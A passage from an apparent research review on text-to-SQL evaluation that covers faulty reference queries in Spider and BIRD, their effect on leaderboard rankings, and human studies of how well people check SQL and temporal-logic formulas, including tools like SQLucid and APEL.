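Sometimes the expert misread the schema. One table lists orchestras, with the year each was founded and the company that records its music. One question is which recording company was founded earliest, but the only founding years in the table belong to the orchestras. The reference query looks reasonable and returns the company that records the oldest orchestra. The right response is that the database can't answer the question, but Spider requires a query for every question.

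Not all of these corrections show that the experts were careless or unable to do better. Zhong and colleagues explain that Spider's creators preferred short, plausible queries because the models of the time were weak and simple examples made learning easier. The ARCS researchers also classed the treatment of ties as partly a convention. But a user who receives one name when two are tied is still misled.

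### How many reference queries are wrong?

Alrashed and colleagues estimated how many reference queries are wrong in three benchmarks: Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA, a smaller set of questions on eight databases. They began with a verifier that runs a query on small invented databases and compares the results with the answers a language model predicts. The verifier rejected 1,067 reference queries. It makes mistakes too, so people had to check its rejections, and checking all of them would have taken a long time.

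The researchers therefore divided the rejected queries into six groups. They separated them by benchmark, and by whether the verifier had accepted a model's query for the same question. They drew 15 queries at random from each group and checked them by hand. The share that was wrong in each sample, multiplied by the size of the group, gives the estimate:

| Benchmark | Verifier's verdict on the model's query | Reference queries rejected | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong |
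|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | accepted | 172 | 14 of 15 | 161 |
| Spider | accepted | 163 | 15 of 15 | 163 |
| KaggleDBQA | accepted | 23 | 14 of 15 | 21 |
| BIRD | rejected | 404 | 7 of 15 | 189 |
| Spider | rejected | 271 | 7 of 15 | 126 |
| KaggleDBQA | rejected | 34 | 6 of 15 | 14 |
| All | | 1,067 | 63 of 90 | 674 |

When the verifier rejected the expert's query but accepted the model's, the expert was nearly always wrong. When it rejected both, the expert was wrong a little under half the time.

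The 99% confidence interval for the total runs from 359 to 910. It is wide because each sample is small and because the researchers added up the lower and upper ends of six separate intervals, a cautious way to combine them. The estimate leaves out any wrong reference queries that the verifier accepted.

Not all the cases counted as wrong had bad SQL. Of the 63 faulty cases in the samples, 42 had a wrong query, 19 had an ambiguous question and two returned unrequested columns. Counting only the wrong queries, the same arithmetic gives about 445 instead of 674. Anyone could have caught some of the wrong queries by comparing them with their questions. The reference query for a question about acres burned in North Carolina selected New York, and another left out the year that its question specified.

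Jin and colleagues report even higher rates. They had an AI agent run test queries on each database and write a report on every example. Human experts then judged each case the agent flagged and looked for similar faults elsewhere. They found faults in 263 of 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection of BIRD questions, and in 76 of 121 examples in Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder set with much longer queries. They counted an example as faulty if the query, the question or the accompanying hint was wrong or unclear, so these counts include more than wrong queries.

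The most common cause was a misunderstanding of the data or the schema, which was present in about 58% of the faulty examples in both benchmarks. In a database about a student club, one event can have several rows in the budget table, but some reference queries did not add them up. Four queries in Spider 2.0-Snow had the same fault as the query that returned 250 for the singers' fees. A join or similar operation had multiplied rows, and the expert had not removed the duplicates. Other faults came from gaps in general knowledge. Some annotators treated "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, although it includes kindergarten, and some left out racing drivers who had finished a lap or more behind the leader.

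The audits disagree a good deal about how common such faults are:

| Audit | Examples | Share faulty | What counted as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | BIRD development set | 6.9% | a wrong reference query, found with GPT-4o and confirmed by hand |
| *Certified Against Which Oracle?* | 508 questions | 17.5% | a defective reference query, estimated from a human audit |
| Zhong and colleagues | 240 Spider questions | 25% | a reference query with a strictly better alternative |
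| Sarı | 759 BIRD questions | 31% | a reference query that at least three of five models judged broken |
| Jin and colleagues | 498 BIRD Mini-Dev examples | 53% | any fault in the query, question or hint |
| Jin and colleagues | 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples | 63% | any fault in the query, question or hint |

Much of the spread comes from what the auditors counted and how hard they searched. The lowest figure counts only the errors that one method found, so it is best read as a minimum. Sarı's figure relies on language models to judge the queries, and they can reject a valid one. No independent people have repeated that review. I put the most weight on the result for Spider, where the researchers gave the original queries the benefit of the doubt and the benchmark's corresponding author agreed with them.

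### What corrected references do to the scores

To measure how much these faults matter, Jin and colleagues corrected 48 of their 100 sampled BIRD examples, changing the query in 41 cases, the question in 19 and the hint in 17, often more than one at once. They then ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on the original and corrected versions. The changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 19, according to co-author Daniel Kang in a post with the same title as the paper.

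| System | Original accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 62% | 81% | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% | 52% | fell by one place | |

Ranks moved by five places on average and by nine at most. Contextual-SQL dropped from first to seventh, and OpenSearch-SQL from second to eleventh. The correlation between the original and corrected rankings was only 0.32, which with 16 systems is too weak to distinguish from no correlation. The ranking on the 100 uncorrected questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so an unlucky sample doesn't explain the change.

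The systems' scores were fairly close together, so a difference of a few questions could move a system several places. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from corrections that made some questions clearer. But CHESS gained credit on 12 questions where the researchers had changed only the reference query. In 11 of these, its query agreed with the corrected one, so the benchmark had originally marked a correct query wrong.

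Corrections can also remove credit that a system didn't deserve. On average, a system gained 16.4 questions and lost 8. Two of the questions that SFT CodeS-15B lost required a count of different items. Both the expert and the model had left out `DISTINCT`, which removes duplicates, so the model's answers were marked correct until the reference queries were fixed.

### Reading a published score

Wrong reference queries put a limit on the score that a perfect system can reach. If *w* is the share of questions whose reference query returns a wrong result, a system that answers every question correctly will score

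$$\text{EA}_{\text{perfect}} = 1 - w$$

A system can score higher than a perfect one only by reproducing some of the experts' mistakes. If a quarter of the reference results were wrong, a perfect system would score 75%. A system that scored 82% would have to agree with a wrong reference on at least 7% of all the questions. Near the top of a leaderboard, a higher score can therefore mean that a system imitates the annotators more closely. Models can learn to do this because Spider's training and test questions follow the same conventions, as Zhong and colleagues note.

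Recent scores depend heavily on how the tester handles these problems. In Sarı's test, Claude Sonnet 5 matched the reference result on 31.1% of the questions for which it had chosen the right database. Leaving out the questions with flagged references raised this to 38.5%. When a jury of models instead reviewed the mismatches and gave credit for acceptable answers, the score rose from 31.1% to 71.0%. Of the 39.9 points added, 22.7 came from answers the jury rated equivalent to the reference and 17.2 from queries it preferred to the reference. The jury reviewed only failed answers, so it could only raise the score, and 71.0% may be too high.

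An overseer therefore can't reliably estimate how many queries will be wrong by subtracting a published score from 100%. For CHESS, that method gives 38 wrong queries in every 100, but the corrected figure is 19. For SFT CodeS-15B, it gives too few. A company would learn more by having people who know its data check a random sample of its own queries against a written standard for matters such as ties and extra columns.

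### What experts miss

Most of the faulty reference queries had already passed human review, so they are also evidence about how well such review works. For BIRD, annotators worked independently and an expert then reviewed the results. The Spider 2.0 team corrected 45% of their examples in a first round of checks and 5% in a second, but Jin and colleagues still found faults in 63% of the examples whose reference queries were public. They audited the August 2025 version, and the Spider 2.0 team has since updated the queries.

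Even experts looking for faulty examples missed many of them. SQL experts at the company Arcwise audited BIRD Mini-Dev and reported 161 faulty examples. A later audit by Jin and colleagues brought the total to 263, so the first had found about 61% of the faulty examples now known. The second audit may have found more partly because it used a stricter standard.

A reviewer can miss an error in a query when they rely on the same false information as the person who wrote it. BIRD's database of California schools has a column called `rtype`, which distinguishes schools from school districts. The benchmark's schema description labelled the column "unuseful", and several reference queries about schools left it out. A reviewer who trusted that description would have approved those queries, even after carefully comparing each one with its question. A language model given the same description is likely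 to make the same mistake, so its agreement with the reviewer is weak evidence that a query is right.

These experts' situation differed somewhat from that of an overseer at work, because they were writing and checking benchmark examples, often about unfamiliar subjects, and nobody was going to act on the answers. An analyst who uses the school data every day would probably know that the table mixes schools with districts. But many of the intended users of text-to-SQL know far less SQL than the experts who missed these errors.

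## Whether people can tell what a formal output does

Understanding a query takes three different abilities: recognising its symbols, predicting its output, and judging whether that output fits the intent. The earlier query used `LEFT JOIN` and `COUNT(*)` to count each singer's concerts. Many people who could define both keywords would not predict that it gives Cleo, who has never performed, a count of 1. A reader who does predict this still has to judge that it is wrong, because the person asking wanted a 0 there.

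People do worse as a task moves beyond recognising symbols. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) describes a test in which students taking a course on Z, a formal language for specifying software, were right about symbols 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time, and incomplete operations 63% of the time. The paper summarises older experiments in which computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on everyday reasoning, particularly when the formulas referred to familiar things. Short courses helped people read the notation but didn't help them interpret it correctly.

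### Reading short formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a small language for stating what must happen over time, which engineers use to specify how software and robots should behave. It adds four main operators to ordinary logic:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(x) | x always holds |
| F(x) | x holds at least once, now or later |
| X(x) | x holds in the next step |
| x U y | y holds eventually, and x holds until then |

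Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied what people get wrong about it. The idea came from a research talk at which the speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor a fairly knowledgeable audience spotted it. The researchers asked students and professionals to put short formulas into English and to write formulas for English sentences. The shares of wrong answers were:

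| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students from a later year, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

People in every group were much better at reading LTL formulas than at writing them, which favours having a model write the formula and a person check it. The error rates may be higher than for everyday formulas, because the study used questions that people had got wrong in an earlier survey. But these formulas were only about a line long, and even researchers who had used LTL before misread about one in seven.

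Many of the mistakes came from a few misconceptions. For a panel of coloured lights, the formula Red U Green is false if red stays on forever and green never comes on, because U requires green to come on at some point. About half of the 57 students seemed to think otherwise. Some people also believed that red has to go off when green comes on, which the formula doesn't require. Others read R → X(X(X(R))) as a rule for all times, but it means only that if red is on now, it will be on three steps from now.

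The everyday meanings of English words probably encourage some of these misreadings. The students used a version of LTL with words for operators, and some misunderstood `after`. Greenman and colleagues renamed it `next_state`, which seemed to help. SQL also takes its keywords from English, and `JOIN` sounds as if it only adds information, but a plain `JOIN` dropped Cleo from the list of singers.

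Several people also misread a rule that whenever red is on, it goes off in the next step and comes back on in the step after that. They paraphrased this as "red blinks forever", but the rule also holds if red never comes on. These readers understood the formula's operators but pictured only the normal case.

### Judging whether a formula is good enough

An overseer also has to decide whether a formula guarantees the result someone wants, which is harder than paraphrasing it. Siu and colleagues tested this task with formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numbers and time limits to operators like those above.

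Each participant saw a map for a game of capture the flag, along with a formula that restricted the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to avoid the red players, reach a flag and bring it home. Participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, whether some plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy the formula at all. Here is an invented formula of this kind:

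$$F_{[0,20]}(\text{at flag}) \land F_{[20,30]}(\text{at home})$$

The formula requires blue to be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps and at home at some point between steps 20 and 30. It doesn't guarantee a win, because it also permits a plan in which blue walks into a red player on the way. Someone who imagines a sensible player could miss this, because they will picture blue fetching the flag and coming back.

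The 62 participants each judged 30 cases and were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give about 33%. However, half of the formulas guaranteed a win, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The participants leaned towards approval. They were usually right about formulas that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about formulas that allowed a loss. This is the worse direction to err in for an overseer, whose job is to catch the bad formulas. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. They found signs of the same bias when they reanalysed the data from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants had also judged whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula.

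Participants overall were barely more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. The 13 who knew formal methods well were very confident in both, with no detectable difference. Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28), so a company couldn't safely let experts approve whatever they feel sure about.

The researchers also presented the formulas as raw symbols, as indented English text, and as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Translating the symbols into words means readers don't have to recognise them, but they still have to work out everything that the formula permits.

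Researchers still often call such formulas interpretable. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and found 25 that claimed people could understand the formulas. Three cited relevant research from the social sciences. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

The 45% may not carry over to SQL. Most participants came from the general public and had just learned both the game and the notation. They also had to consider every plan a formula allowed, whereas someone checking a one-off query has to consider only one database. The game is more like a query that will run every Monday, which has to be right for data nobody has seen yet.

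Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tried to improve people's judgement by making them work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten formulas in a similar game, this time with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. Some participants only gave their judgement. Others first had to draw plans on the map. They had to draw three plans that obeyed the formula and won before they could call it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost before they could call it invalid. For some of the people who drew plans, software checked that each plan obeyed the formula.

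| Condition | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing plans, unchecked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing plans, checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the differences between conditions were not significant. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing. The rise from 45% doesn't mean that people had become better at the task, because these figures exclude eight people who gave up, and guessing was easier with two possible answers instead of three. Drawing plans roughly doubled the effort and produced no detectable gain. Participants did about equally well on valid and invalid formulas, so the bias towards approval did not appear this time.

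The plans people drew suggest why they gave wrong answers. When no software checked the plans, 34% broke the formula they were supposed to obey, so people were mispredicting what it allowed. But on invalid formulas, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn plans that obeyed the formula. They had presumably found the three winning plans the task required and never found the losing one.

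One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and checking whether the formula would stop it. An overseer can check a query the same way, by looking for a row that would make it return the wrong answer. With `age <= 30`, that row is a singer who is exactly 30. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find such cases and show them to people.

### Repairing wrong SQL

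SQL looks easier to read than temporal logic, and more people know it. The main experiment on how people handle wrong queries is by Ning and colleagues, who recruited 26 people on a university campus. Nine had little or no knowledge of SQL, ten had some, and seven were experienced. Each had 45 minutes to repair as many queries as possible, and they worked through 22 on average. The researchers took the queries from their collection of errors by three older models.

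For each query, the software assigned participants one of four methods. In the first, they could inspect the result and edit the SQL directly, with no other help. The second was a copy of the DIY tool, which splits a query into steps, explains each in English and lets people replace wrong columns or values from a menu. The third, SQLVis, drew the query as a diagram, and the fourth, MISP, was a chatbot that took corrections.

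| Method | Queries repaired correctly | Average time for a correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| Direct editing | 55% | 110 seconds |
| Step-by-step explanation (DIY) | 56% | 111 seconds |
| Diagram (SQLVis) | 60% | 116 seconds |
| Dialogue (MISP) | 53% | 129 seconds |

Accuracy averaged 56% and time averaged 116.7 seconds, and neither differed significantly between methods. The only clear difference was on easy queries, where direct editing took 32 seconds and the dialogue took 96. With about 140 queries per method, though, the study could easily have missed a true accuracy gain of ten points. Participants could also ignore the tool they were given, and the researchers then counted the query as direct editing. Experienced users ignored the step-by-step tool about half the time. One found it redundant because "most errors can be found at first glance".

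Participants mostly corrected local mistakes, like `age <= 30`. They repaired about 60% of wrong values and wrong conditions, but fewer than half of the queries with a wrong table or a faulty join. A wrong value is usually in one place, whereas a join affects the rest of the query. Accuracy was 73% on easy queries, 63% on medium ones and 30% on hard ones.

These figures measure repair, which is only part of an overseer's job. Someone may notice that a query is wrong without knowing how to fix it, so the 56% could understate how many errors people spotted. The study also included only wrong queries. Nobody had to decide whether to accept one, so the experiment couldn't test for a bias towards approval like the one in the capture-the-flag game.

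Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, gave 16 people much harder faulty queries, with features such as recursion, where a query refers to its own result. Half of the participants had less than a year's experience of SQL, and four had more than six years. Each participant attempted up to four queries, with 20 minutes per query. They could use ChatGPT (running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5) for three of the queries and only a search engine for the other.

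| | Search engine only | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 16 | 43 |
| Finished | 5 | 32 |
| Finished with a correct query | 1 | 23 |

People working without a model made almost no progress. Those with ChatGPT did far better, but nine of the 32 queries they submitted as finished were wrong. Participants also answered questions that tested whether they understood the query, and only 17 of the 28 answers were correct.

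In a typical attempt, people spent 5.5 minutes working out what the request and the query meant, 1.3 minutes repairing the query and 1.3 minutes checking the repair. To check a repair, 13 of the 16 participants traced the SQL clause by clause, and 13 ran it and looked at the output. Many invented small cases and worked out by hand what the query would return. In five attempts, four of them on recursive queries, participants never got as far as trying a repair.

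GPT-5.4 alone repaired the same queries in 90–100% of runs. The people who could consult it produced a correct query in 23 of 43 attempts (53%). Part of the gap comes from the time limit, and part from people who wanted to solve the problem themselves and asked only for hints. Even so, the models could repair queries that most of these people struggled to understand. An overseer who struggles to understand a query can't add much by reading the SQL alone.

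### Writing SQL and checking it

Ipeirotis and Zheng compared checking a model's queries with writing one's own. They hired 20 people who knew SQL and assigned ten to each of two tools. One was the commercial text-to-SQL system described earlier, which used GPT-4o and let people edit each query. The other was an ordinary SQL editor. Everyone answered the same 12 BIRD questions, with hints that named the relevant columns and operations.

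The text-to-SQL users took 31% less time per question than the people who wrote their own SQL, but they answered only 46% of questions correctly, compared with 64%. With so few participants, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The text-to-SQL users' accuracy rises to 50% if one participant, for whom the system timed out on 11 of the 12 questions, is excluded. The two groups gave similar numbers of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the system and 4.2 without it.

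Of the 65 wrong answers in the text-to-SQL group, 34 came from queries that ran and returned a plausible result. When asked how many authors are named Adam, four of the ten text-to-SQL users submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name. The query also matched authors with the surname Adams, such as Douglas Adams, and returned 39 instead of 21. All four users knew SQL, and the pattern `'%Adam%'` was visible in the query.

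The users may have known the language well enough and still missed this mistake. To catch it, a reader has to know that the percent signs match any text, then think of a name that would match but shouldn't count. People who write a query themselves have to choose the pattern, which might make them think about what it matches. That would explain the difference in accuracy, but the experiment can't confirm it. The system kept no record of the model's original queries, so some of the wrong answers may have come from the users' own edits.

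As in the capture-the-flag game, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Ipeirotis and Zheng recorded people thinking aloud during tasks, and positive remarks did not reliably predict a correct answer with either interface.

### Explanations taken from the query

The most encouraging results come from tools that explain the query and show what each of its steps does. *DIY* introduced the step-by-step tool that Ning and colleagues later tested. The tool links words in the question to parts of the query, explains the query in English and runs it on a small sample of the data so that people can check the arithmetic themselves. An exploratory study with 12 users found that the tool helped people assess answers, but did not compare it with other methods. Some users struggled with the explanations of joins, and the sample could be confusing when its results differed from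 those on the full database.

*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) built on the same idea. The tool breaks a query into numbered steps, such as keeping the records for January or sorting the groups by size. Clicking a step shows the result up to that point, computed on the whole database, and pointing at a column's name highlights the column. If a step is wrong, the user rewrites it in English and a model changes that part of the SQL.

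Thirty people, half of whom had never used SQL, tried SQLucid, DIY and MISP. They had ten minutes with each tool to work on eight Spider questions. All three tools used the same underlying model, which got about half of the questions right before anyone intervened.

| Tool | Finished, out of 8 | Share of finished tasks that were correct | Average confidence, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | 3.0 | 56% | 3.8 |
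| DIY | 5.4 | 67% | 5.3 |
| SQLucid | 6.6 | 85% | 6.4 |

People who had never used SQL got 5.4 of the eight tasks right with SQLucid, and fluent SQL users got 5.9. This small gap suggests that people can find many errors without knowing SQL if a tool handles the notation and shows them what each step does.

The results may be weaker in other settings. The researchers compared their own tool with rival tools they had rebuilt themselves, and all the participants were university students. The 85% excludes tasks that people skipped or ran out of time for. The tool also made queries easier to repair, so the result reflects both better understanding and easier editing. About 15% of the finished tasks were wrong even though people felt very confident.

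A smaller study with eight people compared versions of SQLucid. People got 81.6% of their finished tasks correct with only the written steps, and 84.3% when they also had the highlighting and intermediate results. The extra features mainly saved time, raising the average number of tasks finished from 4.9 to 6.4. The written explanation may therefore account for most of the accuracy, though eight people are too few to be sure.

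One of the researchers also completed 100 tasks with the tool and got 89 right. Five of the 11 failures were misunderstandings. In one, the final query searched for "French" citizens, but the database listed them under "France". An explanation of the query would repeat the word "French", which sounds right to anyone who hasn't looked at the data.

There is some evidence that diagrams also help people understand queries. Ipeirotis and Zheng cite an experiment on QueryVis, another tool that draws queries, in which people interpreted queries about 20% faster from diagrams than from SQL text. The evidence that they also made fewer errors was weaker.

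### Explanations written by a model

SQLucid's explanations come from fixed rules that turn each clause into English, so they always match the query. A language model can write something shorter and more natural, but nothing guarantees that it will be accurate. Take the query that used `age <= 30` to count singers under 30. The two kinds of explanation might be:

| Source | Explanation |
|---|---|
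| Fixed rules | Keep the records where age is less than or equal to 30. Return the number of records. |
| Language model | This counts the singers who are under 30. |

The model's explanation is easier to read, but it hides the mistake. If a model mistranslates "under" as `<=`, it may well describe the query in the request's words, and the reader will then compare the request with a paraphrase of itself. Such an explanation could be worse than none, because it gives the overseer a reason not to read the SQL.

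The literal version has weaknesses too. SQLucid describes a join as merging the data from two tables, which is accurate but omits that the merge may drop Cleo or count Ana's fee twice. An explanation written by a model could include this, and one from a good model often would. It could also give the reason for a condition or mention that a column has missing values. Rules can't supply this information because they work only from the text of the query.

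One way to reduce the risk is not to show the request to the model that writes the explanation. A participant in the study by Sullivan and colleagues withheld it deliberately, worried that it might "influence how it interprets the query". A model that sees only the SQL has no phrase like "under 30" to copy, so it has to work from `<=`. But it also can't say whether the query fits the request, and without the schema it may misjudge what a column means. Of the 60 prompts in that study that contained or referred to SQL, 33 gave the model neither the request nor the schema. Some people limited the model's help on purpose, while others may not have realised that it lacked this information.

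Participants also tended to trust the model's responses, giving them a median trust rating of 6 out of 7 after the session. Yet when they had access to the model, only 14 of their 24 answers to the comprehension questions were correct. The study didn't test whether the model's explanations caused any of the misunderstandings, and SQLucid's results can't settle that because its explanations came from rules rather than a model. Until someone measures how often a model's explanation hides an error in a query, it is safest to show the literal steps and intermediate results, with the model's explanation only as a supplement.

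### The comparison that would measure leverage

None of these experiments measures leverage, because none has a group that sees only the final answer. Ning and colleagues showed the SQL in all four conditions, and both groups in the study by Ipeirotis and Zheng worked with it. In the SQLucid study, users of SQLucid and DIY saw an explanation of the query. MISP users saw no explanation, but they answered multiple-choice questions to clarify what they meant, so they also had more information than the answer alone. A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that compared reviewers who see the query with reviewers who see only the answer.

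In a simple experiment, two groups would review the same answers to the same requests in the same amount of time, and only one group would also see the queries. Some answers would have to be correct, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would look perfect. The researchers would count the wrong answers each group caught and the correct ones it rejected. They would also need reviewers who know the data, because they can sometimes reject a figure just by looking at it.

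Leverage could also differ by kind of error. An empty table looks suspicious even to someone who hasn't seen the SQL, but a slightly inflated total probably doesn't. Testing this need not take long. In the study by Ning and colleagues, 26 people working for 45 minutes each got through about 570 queries in total.

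## Checking a program by its behaviour on small examples

People who struggle to read an SQL query may still recognise a wrong answer if the data are simple enough. One can therefore show them the outputs of several candidate queries on a tiny database, instead of the queries themselves, and ask which output is right. The database has to be a distinguishing example, a small input on which two candidate programs give different outputs.

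APEL, a tool by Zhong and colleagues, works this way. In their example, a user asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. One candidate query lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returns the names on both lists. If Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat, the query returns "Alice", although neither student has both pets. Even an expert could miss this mistake when reading the SQL, but someone who has never seen SQL can tell that the result is wrong.

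The method comes partly from teaching. *Explaining Wrong Queries Using Small Examples* (2019) gives the example of a course in which students practise querying a database of more than five million publication records. A few rows are usually enough to show students why a query is wrong, while seeing the whole database would hardly help.

### How APEL chooses a question

To generate candidates for APEL, Zhong and colleagues had Codex write 4,000 queries for each request, using 200 different prompts. They discarded the queries that didn't run and merged those that gave the same outputs on 1,000 random databases. This merging is approximate, since no algorithm can always decide whether two SQL queries are equivalent. They kept the 16 largest groups and used each group's share of the queries as its starting probability.

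APEL then shows a person the request, a small database and up to six different outputs, along with "none of the above". People make mistakes, so APEL doesn't discard a candidate because of one answer. It adjusts the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$p_t(s) \propto p_{t-1}(s)\; p(r_t \mid a_t, s(i_t))$$

Here *s* is a candidate query, *i_t* is the database shown in round *t*, and *s*(*i_t*) is the query's output on that database. The last factor is the probability that annotator *a_t* would give response *r_t* if *s* were the correct query.

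The best database is the one whose answer should remove the most uncertainty about which candidate is right. APEL measures uncertainty by entropy, and the expected information gain of a database is the expected fall in entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s), \qquad \text{IG}(i_t) = H(p_{t-1}) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(p_t)\right]$$

Qiu and colleagues use the same measure to choose which clarifying questions to ask in words. In APEL, a database on which every candidate program gives the same output has a gain of zero, because the answer can't help choose between them.

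### A worked example

Suppose someone asks for every singer and the number of concerts each has given. The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a query that uses a plain `JOIN`, and 0.4 to one that uses a `LEFT JOIN` and counts `performance.concert_id`. If the database contains only Ana and Ben, both queries return 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben, so asking the user which result is right can't show which query they want. If the database also includes Cleo, who has never performed, only the second query returns a row for her, with a count of 0.

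The annotator now has three options: the list without Cleo, the list with Cleo, and "none of the above". Zhong and colleagues initially assume that an annotator knows the answer with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks an option at random. The chance of choosing the right option is then 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8, and the chance of choosing any particular wrong one is 0.1. If the annotator chooses the list with Cleo, the probability of the `LEFT JOIN` query becomes

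$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.1} \approx 0.84$$

A second answer in its favour raises this to about 0.98. The possible results of the first question are:

| Annotator's choice | Chance of this choice | `JOIN` afterwards | `LEFT JOIN` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana 2, Ben 1 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Ana 2, Ben 1, Cleo 0 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| None of the above | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

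The entropy is 0.97 bits before the question and 0.54 bits on average afterwards, so the expected gain is 0.43 bits. If the annotator never made mistakes, the expected gain would be the full 0.97 bits.

In APEL, each annotator answers at most three questions about a request, and the questions stop early once a candidate's probability exceeds 0.9. In this example, an annotator who leaves out Cleo is finished after one question, while one who includes Cleo has to answer another. Stopping early saves time when the model's top candidate is right, but a careless answer that agrees with the model then gets less scrutiny than a careful one that disagrees, unless another annotator looks at the same request.

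### Searching for a small database

Zhong and colleagues call their search "fuzz-then-drop". Fuzzing is a standard way of testing software with many random inputs. APEL generates many large random databases and keeps the one with the highest expected information gain. It then repeatedly removes a random 5% of the records. If a removal makes the database less informative, APEL tries again up to 20 times and, if every attempt loses information, keeps the best one. It then chooses the most informative version with at most 30 records, or the smallest of these if there is a tie. It runs this search three times and also removes any tables and columns that no candidate mentions.

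A random database can be informative but confuse people, for example by putting the United States in Asia. APEL therefore copies most values from an existing database. It also favours data where each part of a query affects the result, since people find it odd to be asked for the youngest person in a table with only one person.

The search could take several minutes for a single database, so the researchers prepared the databases for their human study in advance, using about 100 hours of processor time. Newer tools are much faster. *Polygon* (Zhao, Wang and Wang, 2025) replaces random search with logical constraints. It describes a small part of each query's behaviour as a formula and uses the solver Z3 to look for a database that satisfies the formula. If there is none, it tries a different part. In one test, each task was to find a database that split 50 queries into two groups with different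 outputs, and every task had a known solution. Polygon solved 94% of the tasks within a minute each. The median time was 3.7 seconds. Tools based on random search were faster when they succeeded, but they solved far fewer tasks.

Random search also works better with well-chosen values. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) describes a tool that fills its databases from a small pool of values, made up of three defaults for each data type plus any values in the queries. If one query contains `age < 30` and another `age <= 30`, the pool includes 30, so the search should soon try a singer who is exactly 30. The search is still not guaranteed to find a difference.

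### Real rows or invented ones

A small example can also come from the real data. Kikot, Shulgin and Xu (2026), in *Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances*, trace which rows contributed to each query's result and keep a few that make the results differ. In one case, a user asks how many accounts of a certain kind are in East Bohemia. One query searches for "East Bohemia" and the other for "east Bohemia". One account and its district are enough to tell the queries apart, because the database stores the region as "east Bohemia". The same approach could expose the SQLucid failure in which a query searched for "French" citizens but the data used "France".

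Real rows follow the data's unwritten rules, so they are less likely than invented rows to confuse people. But they can only distinguish queries that return different results on the current data. *VeriPIE* (2026) describes two candidate queries for unmatched accounts that return the same result as long as every payment has an account identifier. Adding an invented payment without an identifier makes the results differ. A few real rows are probably better for a one-off question, and invented rows are safer for a query that will run again on new data.

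Zhong and colleagues compared APEL's invented databases with Spider's own in a simulation on half of Spider's development questions, with an annotator who always chose correctly. Codex's top-ranked query was right 72% of the time. Accuracy rose to 91% with APEL's databases and to 86% with Spider's. A real annotator could not have worked out the answers on Spider's databases by hand, since they had 33,295 records on average, while APEL's had about ten per request across all rounds.

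### Eleven people who had never used SQL

The human study involved 11 university students who were not studying computer science and had no experience of SQL. They watched a 12-minute video and then worked on 240 Spider questions in batches of 30. On average, 2.5 students looked at each question, and each student answered 1.84 multiple-choice questions about it, on databases with about eight records.

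Zhong and colleagues compared the resulting queries with Codex's first choice and with the queries that database experts had originally written for Spider. The shares of correct queries were:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 78% | 65% | 43% | 36% | 59% |
| Codex and one student | 75% | 71% | 65% | 49% | 67% |
| Codex and all students (APEL) | 83% | 80% | 73% | 47% | 75% |
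| Original experts | 93% | 78% | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| A correct query among the candidates | 91% | 91% | 92% | 69% | 88% |

People who couldn't read the queries therefore matched the experts who had written them. The comparison may favour APEL slightly, because the researchers used APEL to help set the standard by which they judged both groups. The experts had also worked without a model's suggestions. Even so, the 16-point gain over Codex is large, and it was greatest on hard questions, where people reading SQL tend to do badly.

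The students chose the right output only 72% of the time, so it mattered how their answers were combined. The second row of the table shows the results when the researchers eliminated every query that conflicted with one randomly chosen student's answers, with no allowance for mistakes. On easy questions, this did slightly worse than Codex alone. The full method estimates each student's reliability from how often they agree with the other students and with Codex, without using the correct answers.

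Checking this reliably takes time. The students completed 20 batches at one to two hours each, or 20 to 40 hours of work. This yielded about 38 more correct queries than Codex, so each additional correct query took between half an hour and an hour. That may be worthwhile for training data or for a report that a company will use for years, but it is far too long for a casual question. A user checking their own query would need less time, since nobody else would repeat the work, but would not benefit from other people's answers.

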